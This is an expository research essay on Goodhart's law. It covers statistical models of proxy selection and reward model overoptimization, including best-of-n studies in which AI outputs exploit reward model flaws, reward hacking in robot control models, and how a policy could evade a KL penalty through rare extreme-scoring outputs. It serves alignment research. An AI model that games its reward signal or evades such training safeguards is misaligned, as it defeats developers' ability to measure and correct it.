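Selecting harder on a proxy can stop improving the target, and can even make it worse. Neither happens if the target and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how often large errors occur and whether they tend to occur where the target is low.

Researchers discuss such failures under the name of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In its common form, the law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four mechanisms, which Scott Garrabrant had first described in a web post in 2017:

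- Regressional Goodhart: selecting for a high proxy also selects for error, so the target predictably falls short of the proxy.
- Extremal Goodhart: very high proxy values occur only in unusual conditions, where the familiar relation between proxy and target no longer holds.
- Causal Goodhart: someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the target, as a teacher does by altering grades.
- Adversarial Goodhart: other people exploit the proxy for their own ends.

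Manheim and Garrabrant treat "the tails come apart" as another name for regressional Goodhart. Both result from an imperfect correlation between proxy and target, but they differ slightly. The tails come apart when the case that scores highest on the proxy isn't the best on the target, which depends only on rankings. Regressional Goodhart is a shortfall of the target value from the proxy value, so measuring it requires a common scale.

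A reader of the 2017 post thought that Lewis's ellipse belonged under extremal Goodhart. Garrabrant replied that it was regressional, and that extremal Goodhart needs something more, such as a boundary on what is possible. Suppose the proxy and the target are correlated, but no case can lie outside a circle centred on their averages. Moderate selection on the proxy then improves the target. But the highest possible proxy value lies at the edge of the circle, where the target is only average, so very hard selection lowers the target again. A normal distribution has no such boundary. Garrabrant advised people who face only regressional Goodhart to choose the option with the highest proxy anyway.

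### Normally distributed errors

In the model U = V + E, the proxy is the sum of the target and an error. If the target and the error are independent and normal, both with mean zero, the expected target at a given proxy score is

U × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

This fraction equals r², the squared correlation between proxy and target. At r = 0.5 the error has three times the target's variance, and on average a quarter of any proxy score is target. The table shows what this means for best-of-n, which is drawing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. All values are averages for the chosen candidate, in standard deviations of the target:

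| Candidates | Proxy | Target | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.08 | 0.77 | 2.31 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 1.25 | 3.76 |
| 10,000 | 7.70 | 1.93 | 5.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.73 | 2.43 | 7.30 |

The shortfall more than triples between the first row and the last, and so does the target.

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this shortfall the optimizer's curse. People who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Shrinking each estimate towards the average before comparing the options corrects for this, but it doesn't change their ranking if all the estimates are equally noisy and the options come from the same population.

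If some estimates are noisier than others, shrinking them can change their order. Suppose the true values of two projects come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One project has an estimate of 3 with an error standard deviation of 2, and the other has an estimate of 1.5 with an error standard deviation of 0.5. The formula above shrinks the first estimate to 0.6 and the second to 1.2, so the second project is the better choice.

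### Heavy-tailed and rare errors

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa examined what happens when the error isn't normal. With normal variables, a very high proxy score usually comes from a fairly high target together with a fairly high error, since an extreme value of either one alone is much rarer. With heavy tails, a single extreme value is the more likely explanation. If the error has the heavier tail, that extreme value is almost always in the error, so the score provides almost no information about the target.

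Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the exact conditions. Among cases with a proxy score of at least t, the average target returns to its unselected average as t grows if:

- the target and the error are independent, and the target has a finite mean;
- the error is subexponential, meaning that P(E₁ + E₂ > t) / P(E > t) tends to 2, where E₁ and E₂ are two independent errors;
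- the target's tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's, meaning that tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(E > t) tends to 0 for some p greater than 1.

For example, suppose the target is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the probability of an error above t is proportional to 1/t³. Among cases where the proxy exceeds a high threshold t, the average target is then roughly 3/t, or about 0.1 when t is 30.

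A second theorem covers light-tailed errors. If P(E > t + 1) / P(E > t) tends to 0 for the error E, and the target is independent of E and has a finite mean but no upper bound, then the average target among the selected cases grows without bound. Normal errors and errors with an upper bound meet the condition on E. Exponential errors don't, although statisticians usually count them as light-tailed. With a standard normal target and an exponential error of mean 1, the average target levels off at 1.

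If target and error are independent, selection can't push the average target below the population average. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, Thomas and Kwa's technical appendix, explains that a case with a higher target needs less error to pass any given threshold, so passing can only be evidence for a higher target. The "catastrophe" in this model is therefore that selection leaves the average target no higher than the population average.

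Errors can cause a temporary decline even without heavy tails. Suppose the target is standard normal and the proxy equals the target, except that in one case per thousand, at random, it is 10 points too high. Their correlation is 0.95.

| Proxy above | Average target | Share of selected cases with the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.27 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.89 | 43% |
| 4 | 0.13 | 97% |

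Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 removes nearly all the benefit of selection, because few good cases pass the higher threshold but the faulty ones still do. Best-of-n selection has the same problem. The average target value of the chosen case falls from about 2.3 with 100 candidates to 1.4 with 1,000 and 0.9 with 3,000.

The average target in this example dips but eventually recovers, because the error is bounded and so the second theorem applies, not the first. At a threshold of 12, practically every selected case is faulty and has a target above 2, and the average target is 2.37.

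The range-restriction formulas fail here because they assume a straight regression line. A line fitted to the whole population has a slope of 0.91 and predicts an average target of about 5.5 at a proxy score of 6. The true average there is about −3.6, because nearly all cases with that score have a target near −4 and an error of 10. Up to a score of about 5, the average target matches the proxy almost exactly. Only about one case in a thousand scores higher, too few to affect the correlation much.

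### Reward models

A reward model is trained on human judgements to score an AI system's outputs. Developers use it to choose among outputs, or to train the system to produce outputs that score highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this selection becomes stronger. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, selected outputs by proxy score, and checked the gold scores of the selected outputs.

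The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed

R = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their gold scores declined less.

The normal model explains the first term but not the second. The highest of n normal scores grows roughly in proportion to d, so if the errors are independent and normal, the gold score should keep rising almost linearly with d. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a proxy model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then give high scores to answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

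Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and newer proxy models. They varied the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could reach with up to 8,192 candidates. More data raised this peak slowly. It grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only about 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy model, the logarithm itself fitted almost equally well.

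Heavy-tailed errors could also produce such a decline, so Kwa and colleagues looked for them in open reward models. They scored 16,000 texts written by a language model with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores were approximately normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched for texts with extreme scores but found no scores large enough to matter. They concluded that the scores were consistent with light-tailed error, since heavy-tailed error would normally make the scores heavy-tailed too.

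As a safeguard, developers often penalize a model during training for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence, by very occasionally producing an output with an enormous score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Rényi divergence instead, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare outputs more strongly. In the paper's experiments, it kept the proxy closer to the gold score than KL divergence did.

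### When the error depends on the target

Light-tailed errors that were independent of the target should not have produced the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that the error and the target were dependent, perhaps because answers that exploit a flaw in the reward model also tend to be bad. A footnote gives another possible explanation, that the reward models in the earlier experiment had heavy-tailed errors and the open reward models didn't.

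A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post called the assumption of independence implausible, because people mostly worry about proxies that work in ordinary conditions and break down elsewhere. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of smiling dummies. An expert can usually judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one designed to manipulate its readers. Thomas and Kwa had conceded in the post that independence fails in real life. They expected ambitious plans to vary more in quality and to be harder to evaluate. The objection seems right to me about the cases people fear, but the theorems still show that independent errors alone can make selection fail.

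Dependence alone does not make selection fail. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allowed a normal target and a normal error to correlate. The expected target is still a fixed fraction of the proxy:

U × (Var(V) + Cov(V, E)) / Var(U)

They assumed that the target varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive fraction, although Var(V) + Cov(V, E) > 0 is enough. As the threshold rises, the correlation among the selected cases tends to zero while the target keeps increasing. They call this "benign" Goodhart. The same pattern occurs when a firm's test scores become less predictive as its employees get better.

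They also constructed a case in which the target is never negative and the error is heavy-tailed and largest where the target is small. Selecting harder then drives the average target towards zero, its lowest possible value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had already distinguished this "strong" form, in which selection does harm, from a "weak" form, in which selection is merely useless.

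Selecting harder on a proxy can lower the target even when errors are normally distributed, if the errors vary more among bad cases. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied questions whose answers are either right or wrong. Suppose half the answers are right and scores are normal in both groups, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for right answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for wrong ones. Then 66% of answers that score above 1 are right, compared with 50% of those above 3 and 7% of those above 5.

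Yano and colleagues estimate the number of candidates at which wrong answers catch up as roughly

exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

Halving the difference in standard deviations raises this number to its fourth power. A reward model with this flaw could therefore work well at every n a developer tries and fail only at a much larger n.

The counterexample in *Catastrophic Goodhart* is similar. The target is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean zero when the target is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is then unbiased at every value of the target, but very high scores come almost entirely from targets in that middle range. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the average target as the score rises, but the limit should be 1, because within the middle range a higher target makes a high score easier to reach. The paper's conclusion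 still holds, since the target stops improving either way.

### How often selection fails in practice

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, answers in the top eighth by score were right at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. In four of those, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 answers was clearly less accurate than choosing from whichever smaller number worked best, by 6 to 17 percentage points. In three of those four, the best number was one, so a random answer was right more often than one selected by score.

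One of those three was a Starling model with 7 billion parameters. Kwa and colleagues had found that scores from the Starling family were approximately normal, so light-tailed scores evidently don't guarantee that selection will help.

Results also differ between reward models on the same task. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that with several reward models, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose and then fell as n increased. Gui and colleagues found no clear decline on GSM8K with four reward models and up to 256 candidates. In the first study, subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar answers from the scores made accuracy improve consistently with n. This fits the extremal explanation, since the penalty targets answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

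The problem also occurs in models that control robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that as n grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too high. Choosing candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, helped only modestly.

Gui and colleagues also compared ways of predicting where a limit on n would help. They measured each by the chance that it ranks a combination that needs a limit above one that doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.98 for the accuracy of the highest-scoring answers, 0.97 for the reward model's overall accuracy at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and only 0.36 for the spread of the highest scores, which a developer can calculate without knowing which answers are right.
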